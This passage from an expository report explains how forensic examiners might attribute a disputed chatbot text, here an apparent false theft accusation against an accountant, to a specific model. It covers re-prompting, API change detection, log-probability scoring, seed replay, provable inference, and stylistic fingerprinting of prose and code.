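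An odd detail would be better evidence than the accusation alone. If the disputed text gives the accountant a middle name she doesn't have, and the chatbot gives her the same wrong name in 30 of 100 runs while no rival does, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The tester would still have to rule out that the chatbot got the name from a web page, including the forum post itself. The poster might also have taken the name from a harmless chatbot answer and added the accusation of theft.

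An exact repeat of all 300 tokens would be even stronger evidence, since a different model would be very unlikely to produce the same sequence by chance. The likely explanations would be that the same version of the model wrote the text, that another service running the same weights produced it, or that the wording was in the model's input or training data.

### When the service has changed

All these calculations assume that the model answering today is the one that answered on 10 March. This is the main weakness of re-prompting, because an unannounced update can affect either result. The March version may have made the accusation in 12% of runs while today's version never makes it, or the other way round. The company may also have blocked answers about the accountant after she complained.

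Server faults can have the same effect without any change to the weights. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) describes one bug that degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and another that affected some answers from Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's later account described three bugs. InfoQ's summary of that account, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adds that a bug stopped the software from choosing the most probable tokens, and that some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

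Suppose someone had posted a Sonnet 4 answer from late August with a stray Thai word in it. A tester who re-prompted the model in October would not have seen such an error, and might have concluded that the answer was fake. Even a test on 31 August could have misled the tester, because most requests were still reaching servers that worked properly. The tester could not have detected the problem from the product name or version.

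The system prompt can also change temporarily. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Grok might not reproduce its answers from those periods under the normal prompt.

When several companies host a model, the tester has to use the one that served the text. In 2025 Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, compared other companies' versions of the model with a reference version. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity. These figures come from rough statistics on how the model called external tools, so they don't measure how many words differed. Still, because vendors' versions differ, failing to reproduce a text on one vendor's service is weak evidence about a text from another's.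 In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published. Some were further from those weights than a different model would have been.

Hosts sometimes substitute a different model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a newer model twice the size. The company recorded the change in its public log, but a tester who requested the old model by its full name and didn't read the log might not have known that the answers came from the new one.

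### Comparing today's service with an earlier one

A tester can check for changes like these by comparing today's answers with answers saved earlier. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the tester sends the same prompts to the service on both dates and compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token. Counting identical answers wouldn't work, since a small sample of long answers may contain no duplicates at all. The calculation, leaving out a scaling factor, is

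difference = average agreement between two old answers + average agreement between two new ones − 2 × average agreement between an old answer and a new one

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long and pairs from the same date agree at 12 positions on average. If pairs from different dates also agree at 12, the difference is zero. If they agree at only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. To check whether chance could explain a difference of 6, the tester shuffles the dates on the answers many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service has changed.

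Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. The test's median detection rate for altered versions of a model, such as ones with rounded weights, was 77.4%, so finding no difference doesn't prove that the service is the same. When they compared texts by characters, as they had to for models with different vocabularies, the test detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected a swap between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

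The rank-based uniformity test compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the tester takes one answer from the service and usually about 100 from the copy for each prompt, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service is running the same model, the ranks from many prompts should be evenly spread. One disputed text gives only one rank, which can't show whether the spread is even. The tester must also run the genuine model locally, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) acknowledges that this restricts the test to models with published weights. The accountant couldn't use it on a chatbot whose weights are secret, although the company could if it had kept the March version.

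Specially chosen prompts need fewer samples. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the answer. At temperature 0, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change in the model's weights can break the tie, and then it returns only one of them. The tester collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later needs only three new answers to each. Even when the tie is unbroken, three answers to the same prompt all start with the same token 25% of the time, so one prompt isn't enough. The chance of this happening on all five is about one in 1,000.

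The researchers found such prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They then monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier group for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight, including the switch from Mistral to Ministral. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that can use tools. The tester records how often the model chooses each option in a set of prepared situations, then measures how far these frequencies are from the reference ones.

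None of these methods can recreate a missing reference. If nobody saved answers from the accountant's chatbot in March, and nobody outside the company has the weights, there is nothing to compare today's answers with. Samples from the API can serve as a reference only if there is separate evidence that the chatbot used the same model with the same instructions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore advise outside investigators to save inputs and outputs with their times and any version information, and to ask the provider early for its records. If the accountant had found the post on 11 March, she could have collected a few hundred answers that evening.

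Saved samples also have to come from close to the right date. Claude Code's default effort for Sonnet 4.6 was high before 4 March 2026, medium until 7 April, and then high again. Samples from 1 March and 12 April might have matched each other perfectly, even though on 10 March users on the default setting got answers produced with less reasoning. A fault that affects one request in six at its peak, and far fewer at other times, may hardly show up in a few hundred samples, even if it affected the disputed text.

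## Scoring or replaying the text with the model's weights

Someone who holds the March version's weights can feed it the prompt and the disputed text together and calculate the probability it gives to each token. This method, called scoring, involves no random draws, so the tester doesn't have to re-prompt the chatbot and wait for it to produce the accusation again. The tester can also compare scores from different candidate models. If the seed has survived too, the tester can use replay to check whether the random numbers used on 10 March lead to these exact tokens, which can tie the text to a single run of a single version.

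### Adding up the log-probabilities

The model processes the prompt and the text in one pass and gives every token a probability based on everything before it. The log-probability of the whole text is the sum

log P(text | prompt, model) = Σₙ log P(tokenₙ | prompt, earlier tokens, model)

Subtracting model B's sum from model A's gives the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Suppose A's log-probabilities are 0.05 higher per token on average, roughly the difference between giving a token a 63% probability and a 60% one. Over 300 tokens the difference adds up to 15, so the likelihood ratio is e^15, or about 3.3 million. If A's sum were 15 higher than that of each of the other 39 models, the probability that A wrote the text would be 99.999%.

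Each token's probability already takes the earlier tokens into account, so multiplying 300 small ratios doesn't count the same clue twice. But the figure of 3.3 million is correct only if the expert scores each candidate model with the prompt, instructions and settings it would really have had.

The averages per token are also comparable only if both models split the text the same way. If B's vocabulary divides it into 330 tokens, the expert has to compare the totals. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) also point out in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* that different token sequences can spell the same text. GPT-2, for example, can write "a!=b" in at least two ways. The copy on the forum doesn't show which tokens the model chose, so an expert who scores only the standard sequence slightly underestimates the text's probability.

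In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) tested scoring on texts of the same length as the accountant's. They gave Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen models the first 30 tokens of news stories and Wikipedia paragraphs, had them write 300-token texts, and attributed each text to the model that gave it the highest average log-probability. The false-attribution rate was at most 2% for every model. The method missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia-style texts, but no more than 4% of any other model's. Most of the misses probably occurred because the candidates included Llama 2, a close relative of Llama 3.

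This comparison can't include the forum poster, since nobody has his weights. Radvand and colleagues therefore offer another test, which asks only whether the text looks like A's own work. Call the negative log-probability of a token its surprise. At each position the expert can also calculate the model's entropy, which is the average surprise of a token drawn from the model's own probabilities. The test uses the difference:

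gap = average surprise of the text's tokens − average entropy at the same positions

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the gap approaches zero for long texts that the model wrote itself. The model usually gives a person's text a lower probability than text it wrote, so the gap stays positive. Radvand and colleagues proved that both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer, provided the other source differs from A by some minimum amount. If the test tolerates only half as large a gap, it needs about four times as much text to keep the same limit on misses.

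At a threshold that wrongly attributed at most 1% of human texts to the model, the test recognised all of the Qwen model's news texts but only 72% of its Wikipedia-style ones. On factual subjects, people and models tend to write similar sentences. A hit rate of 72% and a false-attribution rate of 1% give a likelihood ratio of 72 for a positive result. That is useful evidence, but an expert who told a court that the ratio was 3 million would need far more than these experiments to support it.

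### How the advantage can disappear

Detection can be less accurate when the prompt is unknown. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) compared several detectors with and without the prompt. It measured them by AUC, the chance that a random AI text gets a more AI-like score than a random human one, where guessing gives 0.5. Knowing the prompt raised every detector's AUC by at least 0.1. In *Glimpse* (2024), detection accuracy with GPT-4 as the scorer ranged from 0.73 with an empty prompt to 0.97 with the best of a few handwritten ones. Both papers were about telling AI text from human text, so the effect on choosing between two models could be larger or smaller.

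A wrong prompt could reverse a comparison. Suppose the poster told the chatbot to invent a theft, but the expert scores the text as an answer to "Who is she?" Model A rarely generates accusations unprompted, so it assigns the word "stole" a probability of 1 in 100,000, while model B, which generates them more readily, assigns it 1 in 100. That one word cuts A's lead by the natural log of 1,000, or 6.9, from 15 to about 8. Two more such words would put B ahead, even though A wrote the text. A later edit can also reverse the comparison. If the poster changed "did not steal" to "stole", the expert scores a word the model never generated, and the change alters the context for every token after it.

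The system prompt and the hidden formatting around a conversation matter too. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies' Llama 3.1 8B services at temperature 0. The answers from two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, differed from the reference more than expected. Both used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably accounted for much of the difference.

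Sampling settings can shift scores by more than the 0.05 in the example. Besides the temperature, many services use top-p, which restricts each draw to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. Karvonen and colleagues generated texts with Llama 3.1 8B under various settings and scored them all as if the temperature had been 1.0 and top-p 0.95. The average surprise was 0.50 when those were the true settings, 0.62 when the temperature had been 1.1, and 0.37 when top-p had been 0.85. A rival model's score for the same text would also shift, so some of the error would cancel out, but not necessarily all of it.

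Top-p can even make it seem that the model could not have written a text it did write. A token outside the permitted group has a probability of zero, and a single zero makes the probability of the whole text zero. Using the wrong temperature, 1.1, put 0.85% of tokens outside the group, which is two or three in a 300-token text. Even at the correct settings, rounding errors put 0.04% of tokens outside it. If these were spread evenly, about one genuine 300-token text in nine would contain such a token. The expert therefore has to limit the penalty for any one token or leave out the top-p filter.

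Unknown settings also make it hard to tell apart versions of a model that differ only in precision. Karvonen and colleagues rounded a Llama model's weights to 4 bits, then adjusted the rounded model's temperature until its average surprise matched the original's. Detectors that relied on average surprise did little better than guessing.

An expert who doesn't know the prompt should score the text under several plausible prompts and settings, using the same ones for every candidate model. Choosing the prompt that suits model A best and using it for all the candidates would inflate the ratio in A's favor. If the top-scoring model changes between reasonable prompts, the scores provide little evidence for any of the models.

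### Replaying the random draws

Replay replaces much of this guesswork with a record of what happened, but the request must have its own seed. *Break Step* (2026) explains how vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, handles seeds. A request with a seed gets its own random number generator, so other requests don't affect its draws. vLLM samples requests without a seed together, so the request alone isn't enough to reconstruct the draws.

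On identical hardware and software, the replay can be exact. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every probability and token matched in 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 chips. When the same test compared H100 chips with older A100s, the scores differed by about one part in ten million. The expert can also regenerate only part of the text. In *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025), Chong, Ohsaki and Ng gave a model the start of its own 792-token answer and had it continue. Regenerating the last 50 tokens took 2.6 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for the whole answer.

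Real services use a mixture of chips and software, which round numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method that tolerates these differences. It relies on a common sampling method called Gumbel-max. The server uses the seed to generate a random number g for every token in the vocabulary, adds T × g to the token's score z, where T is the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token the same chance of selection as the usual probability formula.

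The checker repeats the calculation with the same seed and measures how far the token in the text, c, fell short of the winner:

δ = maxᵢ (zᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (z_c + T·g_c)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, and the seed gives them random numbers of −0.3, 1.2 and 0.1, their totals are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.1. The server should then pick the second token. δ is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token in the text, so it is 0 if the text contains the second token, 0.5 for the first and 2.1 for the third. Rounding can change which total is highest when two are almost tied, but δ is then tiny.

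The checker feeds the whole text into the model at once and judges each token based on the words that actually precede it. One mismatch therefore doesn't alter the rest of the replay, as it would if the model were writing a new answer. The researchers then capped extreme values of δ, for example at the 99.9th percentile of values from honest runs, so that a single odd token couldn't dominate the average. They set the threshold using texts generated correctly on several kinds of hardware.

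More than 98% of tokens typically matched. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, when the checker used an H200 chip.

| How the text was generated | Average δ | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly, on an H200 | 0.00 | Nearly 100% |
| Correctly, on an A100 | 0.02 | 97% |
| Correctly, with different server software | 0.06 | 95% |
| With weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.05 | 93% |
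| At temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.00 | 99% |
| With the wrong seed | 0.27 | 85% |

With 300 tokens, the test distinguished the 4-bit model from honest runs with an AUC of 0.9993 across all thresholds. Over only the thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest runs, the AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 0.79 with 100. The last two figures matter more to someone who has one short text and wants to avoid a false accusation.

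The test is weaker when the checker's hardware or software differs from the server's, because honest runs then look more like faulty ones. In the table, a correct run on different software has a higher average δ than the 4-bit model. Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main set of honest runs because including it would have made real changes hard to detect. The small change in temperature was even harder to detect. When the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, the AUC was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens, but a few thousand tokens were enough when the checker's system matched the server's. A replay of the accountant's text might therefore provide convincing evidence of the version but not of its exact settings.

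A successful replay would still be extremely strong evidence. The 85% match with the wrong seed shows that many tokens are so predictable that the random draw hardly matters. But if the right seed matches 294 of 300 tokens (98%), and mismatches occur independently, the same model with another seed would do as well less than once in 10^13 attempts. The replay would therefore point to one particular run, not just to the model.

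A failed replay is weaker evidence than a successful one because the seed could be wrong. A company could make a genuine answer look like a mismatch by handing over the wrong seed, but faking a match would be much harder. An expert should also check where the mismatches occur. If the poster changed one phrase in a genuine answer, the mismatches should cluster at that phrase and just after it.

Some servers save time by letting a small model draft several tokens, which the main model then accepts or rejects. Karvonen and colleagues did not test their method on these servers. They suggest a way to replay the draws, but the server would have to record whether each token was a draft, a replacement or an extra token from the main model.

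### Processing a text is not the same as generating it

Other methods compare activations, the numbers each layer of the model produces as it processes a text, instead of tokens. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, saves the 128 largest activations from the final layer, along with their positions, in compressed form. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, uses random weights to combine the activations into a few numbers. In both cases, a checker later runs the same text through the model and compares the results.

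Activation-DiFR's fingerprints detected 4-bit rounding with an AUC above 0.999 from just two tokens, without needing the seed. But they show only that the named model processed the text. Someone with the weights could type an accusation by hand, run it through the model and save a perfect set of activations, even though the model chose none of the words. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of reconstructability, as opposed to generation authenticity. Proof of reconstructability may be enough for a customer who suspects a host of using a cheaper model, because producing the fingerprint requires running the right model anyway, but the accountant needs proof that the model generated the text.

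Token-DiFR comes closer to proof because it checks the choice of each token against the seed. But if a poster told the chatbot to repeat an accusation he had written, the output would still replay perfectly, and only the prompt would show that the words were his.

### Mathematical proofs of a model's output

A provider may not want to give its weights to anyone, even a court's expert. Zero-knowledge proofs could make that unnecessary. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to particular weights without revealing them. It can then attach to an answer a proof that lets anyone check that the committed model produced the answer.

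For years, proving that a model had performed a particular computation took too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. If both steps were repeated for every token, a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days.

Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works with a Llama 4 model of about 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights secret. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. According to *Maverick* (2026), proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt took 58.8 seconds on an H100, and checking the proof took about 21 seconds.

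However, FlashProve does not check sampling. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that FlashProve's standard proof covers one token and shows that it was the model's most probable choice. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion. This shows that the reply is plausible for the model, but not that the model sampled those tokens.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including random draws from a fixed seed. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. Across Sable's tests, proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are public.

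Sable also requires a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. The most probable token in this version matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. A provider would have to serve this version to its customers, because a proof about it would not prove anything about an answer from the original. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that covers random sampling, hides the weights and leaves the provider's normal service unchanged. Its published timings are for smaller models, and one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

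None of these methods can easily prove which model wrote an old text. The accountant's company could commit to a set of weights today and prove what they produce, but the proof wouldn't show that these were the weights its chatbot used on 10 March.

### A thousand texts instead of one

Sometimes the dispute is about a whole collection, such as thousands of program files that a contractor may have generated with a banned model. Canonne and colleagues built a tool called Anubis for such cases. It needs the disputed samples and the suspected model's probability for each one, and it draws new samples from the model for comparison.

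Anubis sorts both sets into buckets according to those probabilities. One bucket holds samples with a probability between 1/2 and 1, the next those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. If the suspected model wrote the disputed samples, the two sets should fill the buckets in similar proportions. A second check compares how often particular samples occur within each bucket, since two different models could fill the buckets in the same proportions but with different samples. Anubis attributes the disputed samples to the model only if they pass both checks.

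The researchers tested Anubis on answers to 164 short Python problems, with up to 2,000 answers to each. The suspected models were small versions of DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma, and another model, Stable Code, supplied the other answers. Anubis could tell whether at least 90% or at most 30% of the answers in a collection came from the suspected model, with an AUC above 0.9. It still worked fairly well with 1,000 answers.

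Anubis has almost nothing to compare when there is only one text. The text falls into one bucket, and one sample doesn't show how often the source's answers would fall into that bucket or how often it would repeat that answer. Radvand and colleagues can work with one text because they treat its 300 tokens as 300 observations, whereas Anubis counts the whole text as one observation. Anubis would be more useful if the poster had published a thousand answers to the same question.

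### Who can run these tests

Anyone with suitable hardware can score a text with a model whose weights are public. For a closed model, normally only the provider can, though some services give customers partial access by returning log-probabilities. Radvand and colleagues list interfaces from OpenAI, Cohere and Google that do this for some models, and note that Anthropic's Claude API does not. Where a service returns only text, an outsider can estimate the probabilities by asking for the next token many times at each position. In most of their tests, about 1,000 samples per position came close to the exact result, which means about 300,000 samples for the accountant's text. The service would also still have to be running the March version.

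Replay requires more than scoring does. At temperature 0, a checker needs the weights and the full input but not a seed. At higher temperatures, the checker also needs the seed and the exact sampling procedure, and for a closed model only the provider could have kept them. Even if the accountant's company still has the March weights, without a log it could only score the text, and it would have to rely on the poster's account of what he asked.

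## Recognising a model family by its style

The accountant can't score the text with the chatbot's weights, but she can ask the chatbot and its rivals as many questions as she likes and study how each one writes. A stylistic fingerprint is the set of habits in wording, punctuation and structure that distinguishes one model's text from another's. Comparing fingerprints doesn't require a log, a seed or the exact prompt. On test collections, the best methods identify the right source more than 97% of the time. Accuracy drops when developers release new versions of a model family, and all the published figures apply only when the true source is on the examiner's list.

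### What differs between models

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 answers from each. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the others. GPT-4o's typical phrases included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude's included "according to" and "based on". The openings differed so much that a classifier could identify the right model from the first token alone about half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

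ChatGPT's answers also often had headings and key points in bold, while Claude's tended to use plain lists. Another language model compared the answers in pairs and described ChatGPT's as more detailed and Claude's as more direct. Endings can be distinctive too, such as the "If you want…" teasers that OpenAI cut back six days after the accusation against the accountant.

None of these habits identifies a model by itself, since people also write "certainly". Attribution methods therefore combine thousands of small differences in frequency.

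### Why training leaves these habits

A developer first trains a model to predict a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. The developer then trains it further on example answers and on ratings of the model's answers. If many of the examples open with "Certainly!", the model becomes more likely to open its answers that way, and the difference shows up over thousands of answers.

Pretraining and the later training that turns a base model into a finished one both seem to leave habits in a model's writing. Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on texts from four open models of similar size, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. It named the right model for 87.3% of texts by the base models and 96.3% of texts by the finished ones. Formatting habits come mostly from the later training. From formatting alone, the classifier was right 77.7% of the time for the finished models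 but only 38.5% for the base models.

The researchers traced the habits to the example answers in two further experiments. When they trained the Llama and Gemma base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time, although both had started with identical weights. Distillation can therefore pass on a model's recognisable style along with its knowledge.

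Sampling settings leave much weaker traces. Sun and colleagues used a classifier to predict which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 had produced a Llama answer. It was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Style therefore does little to show that a model version wrote a text under particular settings.

### Counting words and characters

The simplest methods count how often each n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or characters, occurs in a text, and give less weight to n-grams that occur in most texts. The software learns from examples how strongly each n-gram points to each source. For a new text, it adds up these scores and picks the source with the highest total. Using single words and word pairs, Sun and colleagues correctly identified which of the five chat models wrote a text 85.5% of the time. An expert can also list the phrases that contributed most to the result,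 and a court may find that list easier to examine than the output of a neural network.

Short runs of characters work even better, partly because they include punctuation and list markers. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* used runs of two to four characters to sort 5,028 answers from five services by source, with no prompt appearing in both the training and the test data. Accuracy was 97.84%, and hiding brand names and capitalised words hardly changed it. Using only 24 measurements of formatting gave an accuracy of 95.79%.

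The same experiments show that a classifier can easily learn features that depend on how the answers were collected rather than on which model wrote them. A token limit had cut off many of the Gemini answers, which would have made them easy to identify, so the test used only the first 800 characters of every answer. In a separate collection, for which the services had searched the web and many prompts had asked for sources, the classifier attributed none of the 120 Grok answers to Grok. Apparently it had learned what Grok's answers looked like under one set of conditions, and an examiner who tested it only under those conditions would not have discovered this failure.

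### Fine-tuned text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. Sun and colleagues took an existing embedding model, added a final layer that picks one of the five chat models, and trained both on 10,000 answers from each chat model. The resulting classifier picked the right chat model for 97.1% of the answers they had held back for testing.

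To find out what the classifier relied on, they removed one kind of information at a time, then trained and tested it again.

| What was left of the answers | Accuracy among five chat models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words in order, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, with "xxx" in place of the text | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

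The result for shuffled words implies that a model can be identified mostly by which words it uses and how often. Grammar and the order of the argument add less than seven percentage points. Rearranging the sentences of a chatbot's answer would therefore leave most of the evidence intact, but replacing its characteristic words would damage it.

Word counts also depend heavily on the subject. That didn't matter in this test, because all five models answered the same prompts. In the accountant's case, a classifier trained on recipes and travel tips might base its result on words like "clients" and "funds", which come from the subject rather than the model.

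The accountant's text is at least long enough for this method, since accuracy levelled off at about 256 tokens. The classifier still recognised the four open models with 93.0% accuracy when the prompt asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and with 91.4% accuracy when the prompt asked for plain text without formatting. When the researchers trained the classifier on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, its accuracy was between 88.3% and 99.1%.

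### Imitating each family

A classifier learns whatever best separates its training texts, which may be a quirk of one model version that the next lacks. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ATLAS, a method that instead trains a model to imitate each family and checks which imitation best predicts the disputed text. ATLAS resembles scoring with the suspected model's weights, but it needs only samples of the model's output, so an outsider can use it on closed models.

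ATLAS starts with an open 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and keeps its weights frozen. Each family gets a small adaptation made up of some extra weights and a trainable marker at the start of the text. The trainable parts amount to 0.33% of the model. When the training text comes from Claude, ATLAS adjusts only Claude's adaptation and one component that all the families share, to make the model better at predicting the next token of Claude's text. ATLAS never trains the model to output a family's name.

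To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through the model once with each adaptation and compares the results token by token. If ℓₖ is the log-probability that family k's imitation gives a token, then

score of family k = exp(−(1/c) × Σ max(0, ℓⱼ − ℓₖ))

where the sum runs over every other family j, and c is a constant that controls how heavily the score penalises a family for predicting the token worse than another. The family that gives the token the highest probability scores 1. For example, if the imitations of Claude, GPT and Gemini give a token probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, their scores with c = 1 are 1, 0.5 and 0.125. ATLAS calculates the scores with c set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, averages them over all the tokens and names the family with the highest average.

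The max(0, …) in the formula clips each token's score at zero, and a family gains nothing extra for beating the others by a wide margin, so a single token can't decide the result. In a 300-token text, for example, 299 tokens might each have a log-probability 0.02 higher under the Claude imitation than under the GPT one, while one rare surname is 1,000 times more probable under GPT. Adding up the log-probabilities gives Claude a lead of 6.0 from the 299 tokens and GPT a lead of 6.9 from the surname, so GPT wins. With clipping and c = 1, Claude wins by 0.997 to 0.980.

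Clipping makes the scores harder to use in legal cases, because the final score is no longer the probability of the text under each imitation. An expert can't treat the ratio of two families' scores as a likelihood ratio without calibrating the scores first.

### Results on new subjects and new versions

Ko and colleagues also built a test collection, MAABench, with texts from four versions each of five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The training texts came only from the oldest version in each family, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and the tests included three later ones, up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Every family received the same prompts and had to write 90 to 220 words of prose without lists or other formatting. The accountant's text is at the top of that range.

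The training texts were news stories, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. The researchers tested new domains with patent abstracts and forum questions, and also changed the system prompt. They compared ATLAS with nine other methods, including Sun and colleagues' method, which they retrained on the same texts. DA-MTL is another classifier that uses embeddings, and Sniffer compares the probabilities that four open models give to each word. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

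| Method | Familiar versions and domains | New domains | New versions | New versions and domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 99.72% | 97.97% | 84.30% | 74.27% |
| Embeddings, as in Sun and colleagues | 99.56% | 95.04% | 71.98% | 65.27% |
| DA-MTL | 99.58% | 95.31% | 71.08% | 64.99% |
| Sniffer | 76.00% | 64.51% | 51.97% | 47.57% |

The top three methods perform almost equally well on familiar data, so testing on it can't show which would work best on a new model version. ATLAS's accuracy falls by less than two points on new domains but by 15 on new versions. In a separate comparison with fewer training texts, clipping added 4.6 points to its accuracy on new versions and 5.1 points when the domains were new as well.

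All these tests involve choosing a family from a closed list of five. An answer of "Claude" doesn't distinguish Opus 4.6 from Opus 5, and because every Claude text in the collection came from an Opus model, the results don't show whether ATLAS would recognise text from a Haiku model as Claude's. Ko and colleagues also trained on an old version and tested on newer ones, whereas the accountant's examiner would have to do the reverse if she had only today's version and a text from March.

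Identifying the model is harder still when a person and a model both contributed to the text. Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on OpenTuringBench, a collection of texts by seven smaller open models. ATLAS scored 99.80% on familiar news articles and 95.71% on essays, a new domain. Its accuracy fell to 41.92% when the models had revised or continued text by people, though that was still the best result of any method tested. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports a similar problem with academic abstracts polished by language models. Classifiers could tell two models apart 80–90% of the time, but with four models they were right only about 60% of the time. If the forum poster wrote the accusation himself and had the chatbot improve the wording, these lower figures are more realistic than 99%.

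### Attributing program code

The disputed text may also be a program, as with the contractor suspected of using a banned model. Code has strict rules but still leaves room for style, because programmers and models can choose the names, comments, layout and the way they divide up a task.

Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, wrote 300 templates, such as sorting a list of a given size, and filled them in to make 4,000 programming tasks. Eight models solved the tasks in C, and 32,000 programs remained after the researchers removed duplicates and programs that didn't compile. Their best classifier identified the correct model for 95.40% of programs by five models from different developers. It also distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o 97.56% of the time. Since they used each template about 13 times per model, nearly identical tasks could appear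 in both the training and test data, which may have made the test easier.

Code comments were the strongest clue. Removing them lowered one classifier's accuracy at telling the five models apart from 92.65% to 85.45%. In one example, a simple program that prints one line, GPT-4o explained two steps in comments and GPT-4.1 wrote none. A user could eliminate this clue by asking for code without comments.

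Some of the fingerprint survives heavier changes. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 models each write ten programs per task for 250 server tasks, 50,000 programs in all. A classifier identified which model wrote a program with about 96% accuracy among five GPT models and about 94% among ten models. For all 20 models, the paper reports 88.5% in its summary and 86% in its results table. After a tool shortened the names in the programs, accuracy among the 20 models was still 83.6%. The researchers think the classifier relied on how data moves through a program, which differed more between models than within one.

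In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a program's style from its function. They collected 91,804 solutions to the same programming problems by four models in four languages, with and without comments. Their network learns what different models' solutions to one problem have in common, subtracts it, and uses what remains to identify the model. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) report in *Style, Not Self* that, on code without comments, the network reached about 93% on F1, a measure that combines missed and false attributions.

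Barkhordar and Thapa also found that a very crude rule can score highly on a test. When they compared GPT-5's and Grok 4 Fast's solutions to short Python problems, attributing the longer one to GPT-5 was right 97.5% of the time. GPT-5's solutions averaged 18 lines and Grok's seven. A real program's length depends on what the user asked for, so a rule like this could fail completely outside the test. But a trained classifier could still separate most pairs of models after the researchers removed comments and standardised names and layout, so the models' styles differ in more than length and comments.

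### Why 99% accuracy is not 99% proof

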